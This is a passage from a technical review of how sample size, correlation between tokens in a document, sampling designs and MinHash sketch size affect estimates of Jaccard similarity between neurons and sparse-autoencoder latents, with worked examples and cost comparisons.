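We can get the error of $J$ directly from the $M$ sample inputs that activate at least one of the two neurons. If the inputs are independent, each of these activates both neurons with probability $J$, where $J$ is now the value over the whole input distribution. Given $M$, the shared count therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a biased coin. Dividing it by $M$ gives an unbiased estimate of $J$ with a standard error of

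$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{M}}.$$

This is the formula for a MinHash sketch with $M$ in place of the number of slots.

For example, two latents might each be active on one token in 100,000, with $J = 0.5$. If a share $u$ of tokens activates at least one of them, then $0.5u$ activates both. The two activation rates add up to $u + 0.5u$, because they count the shared tokens twice. So $1.5u = 0.00002$, and $u$ is one in 75,000. Two million tokens give an $M$ of about 27 and a standard error of 0.097. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 requires $M = 0.25/0.02^2 = 625$, which takes about 47 million tokens.

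The same calculation for other activation rates, with $J = 0.5$ throughout:

| Activation rate of each neuron | $M$ in two million inputs | Standard error of $J$ | Inputs for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 667,000 | 0.0006 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 26,700 | 0.003 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,670 | 0.010 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 133 | 0.043 | 9.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 | 0.097 | 47 million |

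Two million inputs are far more than necessary for ordinary ReLU neurons but too few for many latents. Even within one autoencoder, some latents can need far more inputs than others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by activation rate and found that the rate falls roughly as a power of the rank. Their exponents imply that the 10,000th latent is active about 30 times less often than the 100th in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and 14 times less often in one with 32,000. In a larger autoencoder, they found latents that were not active on any of over 250 million tokens. If those tokens were independent, we could be 95% confident that each such latent is active on fewer than one token in 83 million, but we would know nothing about its $J$ with any other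 latent.

Rare latents can be important. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for an elevated hemidiaphragm (half of the diaphragm) that was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples but was among the most interpretable in the autoencoder. If an equally rare latent had a $J$ of 0.5 with this one, $M$ would be 212 and the standard error 0.034. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* computes activation rates for some of its autoencoders over 100 million tokens. A sample that large would reduce the error for our two latents from 0.097 to 0.014.

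The standard error, as a fraction of $J$, is always less than $1/\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the number of shared inputs. With 100 shared inputs, it is below 10% of $J$. *Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* (2025) derives a similar limit, about $2/\sqrt{x}$, for two sets that are sampled separately.

When the counts are small, the standard error is only a rough guide, and an exact binomial interval is better. If 13 of 27 inputs activate both latents, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.68. At low $J$, a sample may contain no tokens that activate both latents. With the same activation rates and $J = 0.02$, this happens in nearly half of all samples of two million tokens.

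Establishing that two latents are related is much easier than measuring how similar they are. Two unrelated latents, each active on one token in 100,000, would share 0.0002 tokens on average in a sample of two million. For a pair chosen in advance, even one shared token would be strong evidence of a connection. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* formalises this with a test that compares the observed $J$ with the value expected by chance, which is about 0.000005 here. But all of these calculations treat the tokens as independent.

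### Tokens from the same document

Tokens from one document share a topic, a language and an author. A latent for computer code may be inactive throughout hundreds of documents and then active on dozens of tokens in the next. If another latent is active on the first of those tokens, it is probably active on many of the others too, so each additional token adds less information than a token from a new document would.

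There is some direct evidence that what latents respond to persists through a text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly a model's internal state continued to point in a latent's direction after the latent had been active. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts spliced together from sentences of different documents. This is only indirect evidence that active tokens cluster, because the study measured the strength of the signal, not whether the latent was active again. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that two tokens from the same sequence have similar high-level latents. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard autoencoders can miss structure in the text because they process each token separately.

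To see how much this matters, suppose that the $M$ tokens come in groups of $m$ from the same document, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, within a document, between whether one token activates both latents and whether another does. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{J(1-J)}{M}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

If our 27 tokens come from three documents with nine tokens each, a correlation of 0.2 between tokens in the same document raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.16. A correlation of 1 raises it to 0.29, the same as with three independent tokens.

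When computing time is limited, it is therefore better to take fewer tokens from more documents. But a language model has to process a document's earlier tokens to reach its later ones, so there is little reason to discard any tokens it has processed, as long as we don't count them as independent samples.

### Intervals based on whole documents

Suvorikova and colleagues treat each document as a single observation. They measure the similarity of two latents by the average product of their activation values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than by $J$. For each document, they average the squared activations of every latent and the products for every pair, then average these over documents. The variation between documents determines the standard error, so it doesn't matter how strongly the tokens within a document depend on each other.

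The same reasoning works for $J$. Let $a_i$ be the number of tokens in document $i$ that activate both latents and $u_i$ the number that activate at least one. The estimate $\hat J$ is the sum of the $a_i$ divided by the sum of the $u_i$, which is $M$, and for a large number of documents its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{J}u_i)^2}.$$

Suppose three documents each have nine tokens that activate at least one latent. In two documents all nine activate both latents, and in the third none do. Then $\hat J = 18/27 = 0.67$, and the three differences are 3, 3 and −6. The formula gives a standard error of 0.27, while the binomial formula gives 0.09. Three documents are too few for the approximation to be accurate, but the example shows how much the binomial formula can underestimate the standard error.

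An alternative is the document bootstrap. We draw documents from the sample at random, with replacement, until we have as many as the sample contains. We then recompute the similarity and repeat the process a few hundred times. The spread of the results approximates the sampling error. Suvorikova and colleagues use the same redrawn documents for every pair of autoencoders, because errors from the same documents are correlated.

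They tested the method on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. They trained five autoencoders with 64 latents each from different random seeds, and measured how much the autoencoders disagree on stories about animals and stories about families. Disagreement between two autoencoders ranges from 0 to 2, and is low when latents in one have close counterparts in the other. For each topic, they used 768 story openings of 128 tokens (about 98,000 tokens in total) and counted each opening as one observation. Disagreement averaged 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families, a difference of 0.0264 (95% interval 0.0228 to 0.0300).

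That interval only applies to these five autoencoders. The difference also varies with the random seed used in training, and the standard error from the seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the documents. With 20 autoencoders and both sources of error included, the interval ran from 0.0217 to 0.0305. More documents help us measure how similar two particular latents are, but we need more training runs to know whether retraining would produce a similar pair.

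Suvorikova and colleagues also checked how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. For artificial data with known true values, bootstrap intervals for four quantities at once did so in 94.5% to 95.5% of trials. When they drew samples from the pools of real stories, treating those pools as the whole population, intervals based on the standard error did so in 91.5% to 97% of trials.

The intervals failed badly when rare documents had a large effect. In one artificial test, one document in 200 was of an influential type. The intervals contained the true values in 27.5% of trials with 64 documents, 72% with 256 and 92.5% with 1,024. With 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples contained no document of the influential type, and the intervals failed in all 145 because resampling can't reveal a type of document that the sample lacks.

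This is a serious limitation for rare latents. In the TinyStories experiment, every latent was active in at least 435 of the 768 documents on each topic, so the good results may not carry over to rarer ones. The bootstrap is most misleading when two latents agree on every token in the sample, because every resample then gives $J = 1$ and the interval has zero width. Counting documents is more informative in this case. If $n$ documents activate at least one of the latents and the latents never disagree in them, we can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than about $3/n$ of such documents.

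### Random points, evenly spread points and real data

Kutomanov considers three kinds of sample: existing data, random points in the input space, and points that a special design spreads evenly over that space. The choice affects both which $J$ we estimate and how accurately.

Uniform random points in a box can be used to estimate the ratio of volumes. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, explains that high dimension does not increase the error of plain random sampling. If two regions together fill a tenth of the box, about 200,000 of two million points will land in them ($M \approx 200{,}000$), whether the box has two dimensions or 512.

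The trouble is that in high dimensions the answer is barely more informative than the weights. For a uniform random point in a box centered on zero, a neuron's weighted sum adds up hundreds of small independent terms, so it is close to normally distributed unless a few weights dominate. For two neurons with zero bias and an angle $\theta$ between their weight vectors, this gives

$$J \approx \frac{\pi - \theta}{\pi + \theta}.$$

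Perpendicular weight vectors have $J = 1/3$, and vectors at 60 degrees have $J = 1/2$. We can calculate these values without running the network. With nonzero biases the formula is more complicated, but $J$ still depends only on the angle, the biases and the size of the box.

Uniform points can also fail to activate a neuron at all. For example, a neuron might have 512 weights of equal size, a weight vector of length 1 and a bias of −3, with every input ranging from −1 to 1. Its weighted sum can reach 22.6, so some inputs activate it strongly, but only about one uniform point in ten million activates it at all. It would probably look dead in a sample of two million. Real inputs may activate it regularly, since training tends to align neurons with patterns in the data.

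Evenly spread points estimate the same ratio of volumes, possibly with less error. Latin hypercube sampling, which Kutomanov used in the experiment, divides the range of each input into $N$ equal intervals and places one point in each. Sobol sequences also spread the points evenly over combinations of inputs. Kutomanov says the error of such sequences falls as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but that their advantages diminish far above 100 dimensions.

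The faster rate does not apply to neurons. Owen measures evenness by whether boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain the right share of points, and the $1/N$ rate requires a function with limited total variation. A neuron's boundary usually cuts across the axes at an angle, and its bit jumps from 0 to 1 there. *Sensitivity estimation of conditional value at risk using randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2019) notes that functions with jumps usually have unlimited variation. For randomised evenly spread points and functions of this kind in $d$ dimensions, *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary of the unit cube* (2017) gives an error of about

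$$N^{-\frac12-\frac{1}{4d-2}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. In two dimensions this is $N^{-2/3}$, which for 16,000 points is about five times better than random sampling if the constants are similar. In 512 dimensions, the improvement for two million points is 0.7%.

A cleverer design is unlikely to do much better for every neuron at once. Suppose we want to choose half of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions so that every half-space contains nearly equal numbers of chosen and unchosen points. *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026) recounts that, for some sets of points, even the best choice leaves a half-space with an imbalance of the order of $n^{1/2-1/(2d)}$. For $d = 512$ the exponent is about 0.499, compared with 0.5 for a typical half-space when the points are chosen at random.

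Evenly spread points can still reduce the error by a constant factor. Latin hypercube sampling removes nearly all the error from the part of a function that is a sum of separate effects of each input. For two neurons with zero bias and perpendicular weight vectors, with each neuron's weights spread over many inputs, this part accounts for about 64% of the variance of each estimated activation rate, but only 21% of the variance of the estimated $J$. Latin hypercube sampling therefore reduces the standard error of $J$ by about 11%, which we could also achieve by using 27% more random points.

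Owen warns that 1,000 points from a design made for sample sizes that are powers of two can be worse than 512, so a Sobol sample should have 2,097,152 (2^21) points rather than two million. The binomial formula doesn't give the standard error for these designs, because the points aren't independent. Owen recommends repeating the whole design about ten times with different randomisations and estimating the standard error from the variation between the repeats.

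Real data is the better choice for most questions about what a network does in use, because it lets us estimate $J$ on the input distribution. But Kutomanov points out that datasets can omit important kinds of input and contain many near-duplicates. Near-duplicates have the same effect as tokens from one document, so we should remove them or count them as a single document.

Collecting enough data for rare latents takes a lot of compute, but $J$ ignores inputs on which neither latent is active. If a fast filter, such as a keyword search, finds every document that activates at least one of the two latents, we can skip the rest without changing $J$. However, the filter must not favor either latent. In the twelve-input example, $J$ is 0.5, but if we keep only the five inputs that activate neuron A, three of them also activate neuron B and $J$ appears to be 0.6.

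## How do sample size and sketch size together limit accuracy?

A sketched estimate has random error from both the draw of sample inputs and the draw of orderings. These two errors are nearly independent, so the larger one mostly determines the total, and reducing the smaller one does little to improve accuracy.

### The combined error

Let $J$ be the similarity over the whole input distribution and $J_S$ the similarity on the sample, where $M$ inputs activate at least one of the two neurons. For a given sample, sketches average out to $J_S$ with variance $J_S(1-J_S)/K$. From sample to sample, $J_S$ varies around $J$ with variance $J(1-J)/M$ if the inputs are independent. By the law of total variance, the variance of the final estimate is the average of the first plus the second:

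$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{E[J_S(1-J_S)]}{K} + \frac{J(1-J)}{M}.$$

The average of $J_S^2$ is $J^2$ plus the variance of $J_S$, so the expectation on the right equals $J(1-J)(1-1/M)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = J(1-J)\left(\frac1M + \frac1K - \frac1{MK}\right).$$

As a check, the bracket equals 1 for any $M$ when there is only one slot. This is correct because one slot can only give an estimate of 0 or 1.

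These are the standard errors for $J = 0.5$ and 512 slots:

| $M$ | Error from the sample alone | Error with the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.022 |

Once $M$ is well above $K$, more inputs hardly help. At $M = 1{,}000$, doubling the slots from 512 to 1,024 reduces the error to 0.022, as much as using a thousand times as many inputs would. At $M = 100$, adding inputs helps more than adding slots, since even an unlimited number of slots would only reduce the error from 0.055 to 0.050.

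Kutomanov chooses the two sizes separately, taking two million inputs from the VC calculation and 100 to 1,000 slots as a practical compromise. For two neurons that are each active on a quarter of inputs, with $J = 0.5$, $M$ is 667,000, over a thousand times the number of slots, $K$. About 15,000 inputs would make $M$ ten times $K$ and give an error within 5% of the error with two million inputs. For two latents that are each active on one token in 20,000, $M$ is only about 133. The sample size then limits accuracy more than the sketch size does, and sketching only raises the error from 0.043 to 0.049.

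If the inputs are tokens from the same documents, the sample's $J$ varies more. Let $V$ be its variance, estimated from whole documents. The same derivation then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = V\left(1-\frac1K\right) + \frac{J(1-J)}{K}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 tokens in the second row of the table come from 100 documents, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each document. $V$ is then 2.8 times as large as for independent tokens, and the total error rises from 0.027 to 0.034. The sketch contributes almost the same error as before, so extra slots become less useful when tokens are clustered, while adding documents helps more.

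### Raw bits as a rival to MinHash

A sketch of 512 slots with 32 bits each takes up 16,384 bits. A much simpler way to use the same memory is to choose 16,384 inputs at random, the same ones for every neuron, and keep each neuron's signature on only those inputs. We can then compute $J$ directly from those bits, without hashing.

Which is more accurate depends on how many useful inputs each method examines. Let $u$ be the share of inputs that activate at least one of the two neurons. Among 16,384 random inputs, about $16{,}384u$ do so, and the variance is

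$$\frac{J(1-J)}{16{,}384\,u}.$$

MinHash has a variance of $J(1-J)/512$ if the sample is large. Raw bits have the same variance when $u$, the fraction of inputs that activate at least one of the neurons, is $512/16{,}384 = 1/32$. This threshold doesn't depend on $J$ or on the amount of memory. For every 32 bits, MinHash draws one input that is certain to activate at least one of the neurons, while raw bits cover 32 inputs, of which $32u$ do so.

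For two neurons with activation rate $r$ each, $u = 2r/(1+J)$. At $J = 0.5$, the break-even point corresponds to each neuron being active on about 1 input in 43, or 2.3%. Neurons in trained ReLU networks are usually active more often than this. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports activation rates for squared ReLU, which is active on the same inputs as ReLU. In a language model with 162 million parameters, the average rate was about 50% at the start of training and soon fell to 18%. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, it was 7%. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8% of the values are zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with ReLU, so the average activation rate is about 5%. Some of those zeros come from dead neurons, so the other neurons are active a little more often than 5%.

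At a 7% activation rate and $J = 0.5$, the 16,384 raw bits include about 1,600 inputs that activate at least one of the two neurons. This gives a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.022 for MinHash. Raw bits also require running the network on only 16,384 inputs instead of millions. However, these activation rates are averages over whole models, and a layer that averages 7% may contain many neurons that are active on less than 1% of inputs.

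Latents are on the other side of the break-even point. For two that are each active on one token in 20,000, we would expect 16,384 random tokens to include about one that activates either of them, which makes it impossible to estimate $J$. MinHash can use a much longer sample without taking up more memory. (If a latent is active on only a hundred inputs in that sample, we can simply store the list.)

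### Slots with fewer bits

The comparison so far is unfair to MinHash because it uses 32 bits per slot. A position in a list of two million inputs needs only 21 bits, and with slots of that size the break-even point is 1 input in 21. In *b-Bit Minwise Hashing*, Li and König (2009) shrink the slots much further by keeping only the lowest $b$ bits of each position. When $b$ is 1, the smallest possible value, each slot records only whether the position is odd or even.

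But if we keep only the last bit of each position, different positions can agree by accident. In the ten-slot example, neurons A and B differed in slots 1, 4, 7 and 9. In slot 1, A's entry is second in the ordering and B's is fourth, so both positions are even. In slots 4 and 7, both positions are odd. These three slots now match, so nine of the ten slots agree instead of six.

We can correct for this because we know how often such accidents happen. Suppose both neurons have activation rate $r$, and take a slot where they store different inputs. Whichever neuron's entry comes second is some number of places $g$ behind the other's. In a long, random ordering, each input after the first entry activates the second neuron with a probability of about $r$, so the probability that $g = n$ is $r(1-r)^{n-1}$. The last bits agree when $g$ is even. Adding up the even cases gives

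$$a = r(1-r) + r(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

This is close to 1/2 for rare neurons and 1/3 for neurons that are active half the time. A slot therefore agrees with probability $J + a(1-J)$. If $\hat E$ is the share of slots that agree, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat J = \frac{\hat E - a}{1 - a},$$

which is unbiased and has variance

$$\frac{(1-J)(1-r+J)}{K}.$$

Li and König also give a version for unequal rates. With the rates of A and B, it turns 0.9 into about 0.83, still far from 0.5. The formula assumes a long list of inputs, so it is only rough here. Ten one-bit slots contain less information than ten full ones, so the standard error is about 0.24 instead of 0.16.

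But we can fit 32 one-bit slots into the space of one 32-bit slot. At $J = 0.5$, a one-bit slot has at most three times the variance of a full slot, so the same accuracy takes at least 10.7 times less memory. Li and König tested their formulas on several pairs of words, comparing the sets of web pages that contain each word. They ran 25,000 simulations for each pair, and the measured errors matched the theory almost exactly. The saving depends heavily on similarity. It was 15.5-fold for "Kong" and "Hong", with a $J$ of 0.925, but only 3.4-fold for "low" and "pay", with a $J$ of 0.112.

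This moves the break-even point with raw bits a long way. With one bit per slot, both methods have 16,384 units of memory, and setting their variances equal gives an activation rate of

$$r = \frac{1 + J - \sqrt{1-J^2}}{2}.$$

At $J = 0.5$ this is 32%, up from 2.3% with full slots. About 42% of inputs would have to activate at least one neuron before raw bits became the better choice. The next table shows the total standard error at $J = 0.5$, with 16,384 bits per neuron and a sample of two million independent inputs for MinHash:

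| Activation rate of each neuron | Raw bits | 512 slots of 32 bits | 16,384 slots of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0048 | 0.0221 | 0.0055 |
| 18% | 0.0080 | 0.0221 | 0.0064 |
| 7.3% | 0.0125 | 0.0221 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.0338 | 0.0223 | 0.0074 |
| 0.1% | 0.1070 | 0.0241 | 0.0118 |

So for typical trained neurons, one-bit MinHash is the most accurate, followed by raw bits and then ordinary MinHash. Raw bits are more accurate than one-bit MinHash only for neurons that are active about as often as in an untrained network. In the last row, most of the one-bit sketch's error comes from the sample, so adding slots would no longer help much.

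One-bit slots do worse when $J$ is small, because accidental agreements then far outnumber real ones. For rare neurons and $b$ bits per slot, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{(1-J)}{K}\left(J + \frac{1}{2^b-1}\right).$$

With the total memory fixed, the best slot size is one bit at $J = 0.5$, five bits at $J = 0.1$ and eight bits at $J = 0.02$. Every pair in the layer is compared using the same set of sketches, so a compromise such as four bits may be best. For the same accuracy, 32-bit slots need seven times as much memory as four-bit slots at $J = 0.5$, and 1.8 times as much at $J = 0.02$. When Li and König searched 10,000 news articles for near-duplicates, four-bit slots gave almost the same precision as 32-bit slots.

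### What short slots cost

Using more slots also takes more computation, because every slot needs its own ordering and another pass over each neuron's active inputs. Filling 16,384 one-bit slots therefore takes 32 times as much work as filling 512 full ones. The faster sketch by Dahlgaard and colleagues avoids most of these passes, and they suggest cutting its entries to $b$ bits for use in classifiers.

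We can also reduce the number of orderings. A method called CMinHash shuffles the inputs once, draws a single second ordering, and shifts that ordering by one place for each new slot. Reusing an ordering sounds as if it should make the estimate worse. In fact the slots become very slightly negatively correlated, so the variance falls. Kang, Hood and Wong (2026), in *Understanding Circulant Permutation to Extend the CMinHash Estimator*, derive a simple approximation for full-width slots. When $M$ is a fixed share of the $N$ inputs, the variance is that of ordinary MinHash multiplied by

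$$1 - \frac{K-1}{2N - M - 1}.$$

With two million inputs and 512 slots, the reduction is less than 0.03%. This gain in accuracy is negligible, so the reason to use CMinHash for neurons is that it needs two orderings instead of hundreds.

With full slots, we can merge two neurons' sketches by keeping the earlier position in each slot. The result is the sketch of a combined signature, with a 1 wherever either neuron is active, which could be useful for treating a group of latents as one unit. *HyperMinHash* (2017) points out that *b*-bit sketches cannot be merged this way, because they keep only the last bits of each position, which do not reveal which position came first.

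The order of the positions can even improve the estimate of $J$ itself. Li and König (2011), in *Accurate Estimators for Improving Minwise Hashing and b-Bit Minwise Hashing*, count how often the slots agree and how often each set's entry comes first, then combine these three counts with the known sizes of the sets. For neurons, the sizes are the numbers of active inputs, so this requires storing one extra number per neuron. Li and König show that the ordinary estimate is optimal only when both sets have the same size.

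The gain is greatest when nearly all the inputs that activate one neuron also activate a much broader one. Suppose A is active on 20% of inputs and B on 2%, and 90% of B's active inputs also activate A. Then $J$ is only 0.089. B's entry comes before A's in a slot only when that slot has landed on one of the few inputs that activate B alone, so the rarity of such slots is strong evidence that B lies mostly inside A. With 512 slots, the standard error falls from 0.0126 to 0.0045, the same reduction as using nearly eight times as many slots. In a test with the words "a" and "test" ($J = 0.05$, with 90% of the smaller set inside the larger), Li and König found that the mean squared error fell by about a factor of ten. They also developed versions for *b*-bit sketches, so short slots do not completely rule out this method.

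### Random neurons in high dimensions

Whether a standard error of 0.02 is small depends on how much the similarities in a layer differ from each other. We can calculate this exactly in one case.

Suppose two neurons have zero bias and an angle $\theta$ between their weight vectors, and the input distribution is rotationally symmetric, so every direction is equally likely. Whether the neurons are active depends only on the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors. In that plane, each neuron is active on a half-circle of directions. The two half-circles overlap on an arc of length $\pi - \theta$, as in the proof in *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026), and together they cover an arc of length $\pi + \theta$. Dividing the overlap by the total gives $J = (\pi - \theta)/(\pi + \theta)$. This formula is exact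 here, but was approximate for uniform points in a box.

*Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) inverts the formula to recover the angles between a network's weight vectors from how often both outputs in a pair are positive.

Suppose the weight vectors are random. In two dimensions, every angle between 0 and 180 degrees is equally likely, and $J$ has a standard deviation of 0.28. In high dimensions, nearly all random vectors are almost perpendicular. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that in $p$ dimensions the angle is approximately normally distributed around 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{p-2}$ radians. For $p = 512$ this is 0.044 radians, or 2.5 degrees.

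At 90 degrees, $J$ is 1/3 and changes at a rate of $8/(9\pi) \approx 0.28$ per radian. In a layer with 512 inputs, the angles have a standard deviation of 0.044 radians, so the similarities cluster around 1/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The standard error of a 512-slot sketch at $J = 1/3$ is 0.021, which is larger than this spread.

Nearly three quarters of the variance among the estimates is therefore noise. If we pick two pairs of neurons at random, with no neuron in common, the sketch puts them in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) proves that the angles between a fixed number of random vectors behave like independent normal variables as the dimension grows, so the pairs have no hidden pattern that would help us separate signal from noise. The typical difference in $J$ between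 two pairs is 0.014, and the improved version of Kutomanov's bound requires about 30,000 slots to guarantee the right order with 95% probability for a difference that small.

The highest estimates are misleading too. A formula by Cai and colleagues for the smallest angle among many random vectors implies that the closest two of 2,048 neurons are about 78 degrees apart, so the highest true $J$ in the layer is about 0.40. The highest of the 2.1 million estimates from a 512-slot sketch would be about 0.46, by a normal approximation. The pair with this estimate would typically have a true $J$ of about 0.37, so it would probably not be the closest pair.

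Raw bits are much more accurate here, because three quarters of inputs activate at least one of two perpendicular neurons. With the same 16,384 bits per neuron, raw bits give a standard error of 0.0043, a third of the spread in $J$, and rank two random pairs of neurons correctly about 90% of the time.

The problem remains when the neurons are sparser. If the inputs are normally distributed and the biases are negative enough for each neuron to be active on 7.3% of inputs, as in Nemotron-H, $J$ clusters around 0.038 instead, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. That is still below the 512-slot sketch's error of 0.008.

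In Kutomanov's two-input networks, similarities between neurons vary so widely that an error of 0.02 has little effect on the ranking. Good results there are weak evidence that the same sketch could rank neurons with 512 inputs. Similarities in a trained layer may be spread out much more than in this calculation, because trained weights are not random and real inputs are not rotationally symmetric. A 512-slot sketch can also reliably find close matches, even in a layer where it cannot rank the other pairs. For example, two zero-bias neurons at an angle of 30 degrees have a $J$ of 0.71, about 18 standard errors above the random pairs.

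## When is sketching cheaper than comparing activations exactly?

For a layer of 2,048 neurons observed on two million inputs, a laptop can compare all the pairs exactly in about a minute, and the usual way of building sketches takes more work than it saves. Kutomanov nevertheless argues for sketching such a layer, concluding that direct comparison is impractical because comparing the neurons' signatures takes about 8 trillion elementary operations and storing them takes 512 MB of memory.

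### Exact comparison of one layer

A phone has enough memory for 512 MB of signatures. Sketching does not save this memory in Kutomanov's procedure anyway, because the procedure computes the full signatures to remove dead neurons and duplicates before it sketches the rest.

The figure of 8 trillion comes from comparing one bit at a time and comparing each pair twice. Processors handle 64 bits at once, and a signature of two million bits fits into 31,250 64-bit words. To compare two neurons, we take each pair of matching words from their signatures, keep a 1 only where both words have a 1, and count the ones. Most processors have a dedicated instruction for this count. Adding up the counts gives the number of shared inputs, and we compute $J$ from that number and the two neurons' own counts. If each pair of words takes one step, comparing all 2.1 million pairs of neurons takes about 66 billion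 steps. A single processor core that does a billion steps per second finishes in 66 seconds.

A matrix product gives the same counts. Let $S$ be the matrix of signature bits, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. To get the entry of $SS^\top$ for two neurons, we multiply their bits for each input and add up the products. A product is 1 only when both bits are 1, so the entry is the shared count. The diagonal entries are the neurons' own counts. Computing $SS^\top$ takes 8.4 trillion multiply-adds, about the same as Kutomanov's figure, but graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this operation. At 10 trillion per second, well below the peak speed of a current data-center GPU, it takes less than a second.

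Now compare this with the cost of sketching. To guarantee the right order for distances 0.1 apart, Kutomanov's bound asks for 738 slots. Suppose each neuron is active on half of the inputs. The standard method hashes each of its million active inputs once for every slot:

| Step | Work for 2,048 neurons and two million inputs |
|---|---|
| Computing the activations (512 inputs per neuron) | 2.1 trillion multiply-adds |
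| Comparing all pairs exactly, 64 bits at a time | 66 billion word steps |
| Comparing all pairs exactly, as a matrix product | 8.4 trillion multiply-adds |
| Building 738-slot sketches | 1.5 trillion hash steps |
| Comparing all pairs of sketches | 1.5 billion slot comparisons |

These steps are not equally fast, but the main result is clear enough. Comparing sketches takes about one-fortieth as many steps as comparing activations exactly, but building the sketches takes about 23 times as many steps as the exact comparison. Kutomanov acknowledges that for neurons that are often active, building the sketches can take as much computation as computing the signatures, or more. Both methods also need the activations, so faster sketching would not change the first row of the table.

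### Exact comparison of tens of thousands of latents

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so exact comparison is harder for autoencoders, which have many latents. Two recent studies still compared latents exactly on ten million tokens.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in neighboring layers of GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 layers has an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, which gives about 6.6 billion pairs. They could not store all 3 trillion activation values, so they ran 4,096 tokens at a time through the model, added the results to running counts for every pair, and discarded the activations. They then computed $J$ and three other measures from the totals.

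Counting the shared inputs as a matrix product takes about 66 quadrillion multiply-adds, or just under two hours at 10 trillion per second. Running the model and its autoencoders takes about a twentieth as much computation, so sketches could have reduced the larger part of the work. The scores would still have taken up about 100 GB, because there were four for every pair and an estimated score needs as much space as an exact one.

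Balcells and colleagues say that run time kept them from using billions of tokens. They recomputed one measure, the Pearson correlation, on 100 million tokens, and the mean absolute difference from the ten-million-token result was 0.00019. But in one pair of layers, 86% of the latent pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the ten million tokens. Most correlations are therefore close to zero in both samples, and a few large changes among related latents would hardly affect the mean.

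*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,288 latents from Mamba-130m with 32,768 from Pythia-70m. It recorded which latents were active on each of ten million tokens of Wikipedia, computed $J$ for all 403 million pairs, and kept the Pythia latent with the highest $J$ for each Mamba latent.

Nagaraj and colleagues also used a matrix product, which takes about 4 quadrillion multiply-adds, or seven minutes at the same speed. Memory was the harder problem. At two bytes per entry, the two activation matrices would take up about 900 GB, and the GPU had 24 GB. They therefore loaded the tokens from disk in batches and processed the Pythia latents 512 at a time. The counts for all 403 million pairs take up only 1.6 GB, so batching the tokens would have been enough without also splitting up the latents.

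They stored the bits in bfloat16, a two-byte number format, but kept the running totals in a four-byte format, a choice worth copying. They did this to prevent overflow, but the real danger is rounding, since the two formats cover about the same range. Bfloat16 cannot represent 257, so a total that grows by one at a time gets stuck at 256. The four-byte format represents every whole number up to 16.8 million exactly, which is enough for ten million tokens.

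### Building a sketch without a pass for every slot

We can also avoid the 1.5 trillion hash steps. If we have the full signatures, we can fill a slot by going down a shuffled list of inputs and stopping at the first active one, as in the ten-slot example. For a neuron that is active half the time, this takes two lookups per slot on average, so all 2,048 sketches take about three million lookups, plus the work of shuffling. For a neuron with activation rate $r$, a slot takes about $1/r$ lookups, compared with $rN$ hash steps for the standard method. Filling a slot therefore takes fewer lookups than hash steps when $r$ is above $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1 in 1,414 for two million inputs.

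This shortcut also shows how little of the sample such a sketch uses. If each of the 2,048 neurons is active on a random half of the inputs, we typically have to go only about 12 places down a list before all of them have an entry. The 738 lists together use about 9,000 inputs. We could have run the network on those alone and saved over 99% of the cost of computing activations. (And having done so, we would get a better estimate from the raw bits than from the sketch.)

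We need a different method for neurons that are rarely active and for activations that we process once and discard. CMinHash, which Kang and colleagues analyze, does not help in these cases because it still finds a separate minimum for every slot.

Li, Owen and Zhang (2012), in *One Permutation Hashing for Efficient Search and Learning*, use a single ordering for all the slots. They shuffle the inputs once, cut the list into $K$ equal bins, and keep the first active input in each bin. Take the ordering 9, 3, 12, 6, 1, 8, 5, 2, 10, 7, 11, 4 from the twelve-input example and cut it into six bins:

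| Bin | 9, 3 | 12, 6 | 1, 8 | 5, 2 | 10, 7 | 11, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
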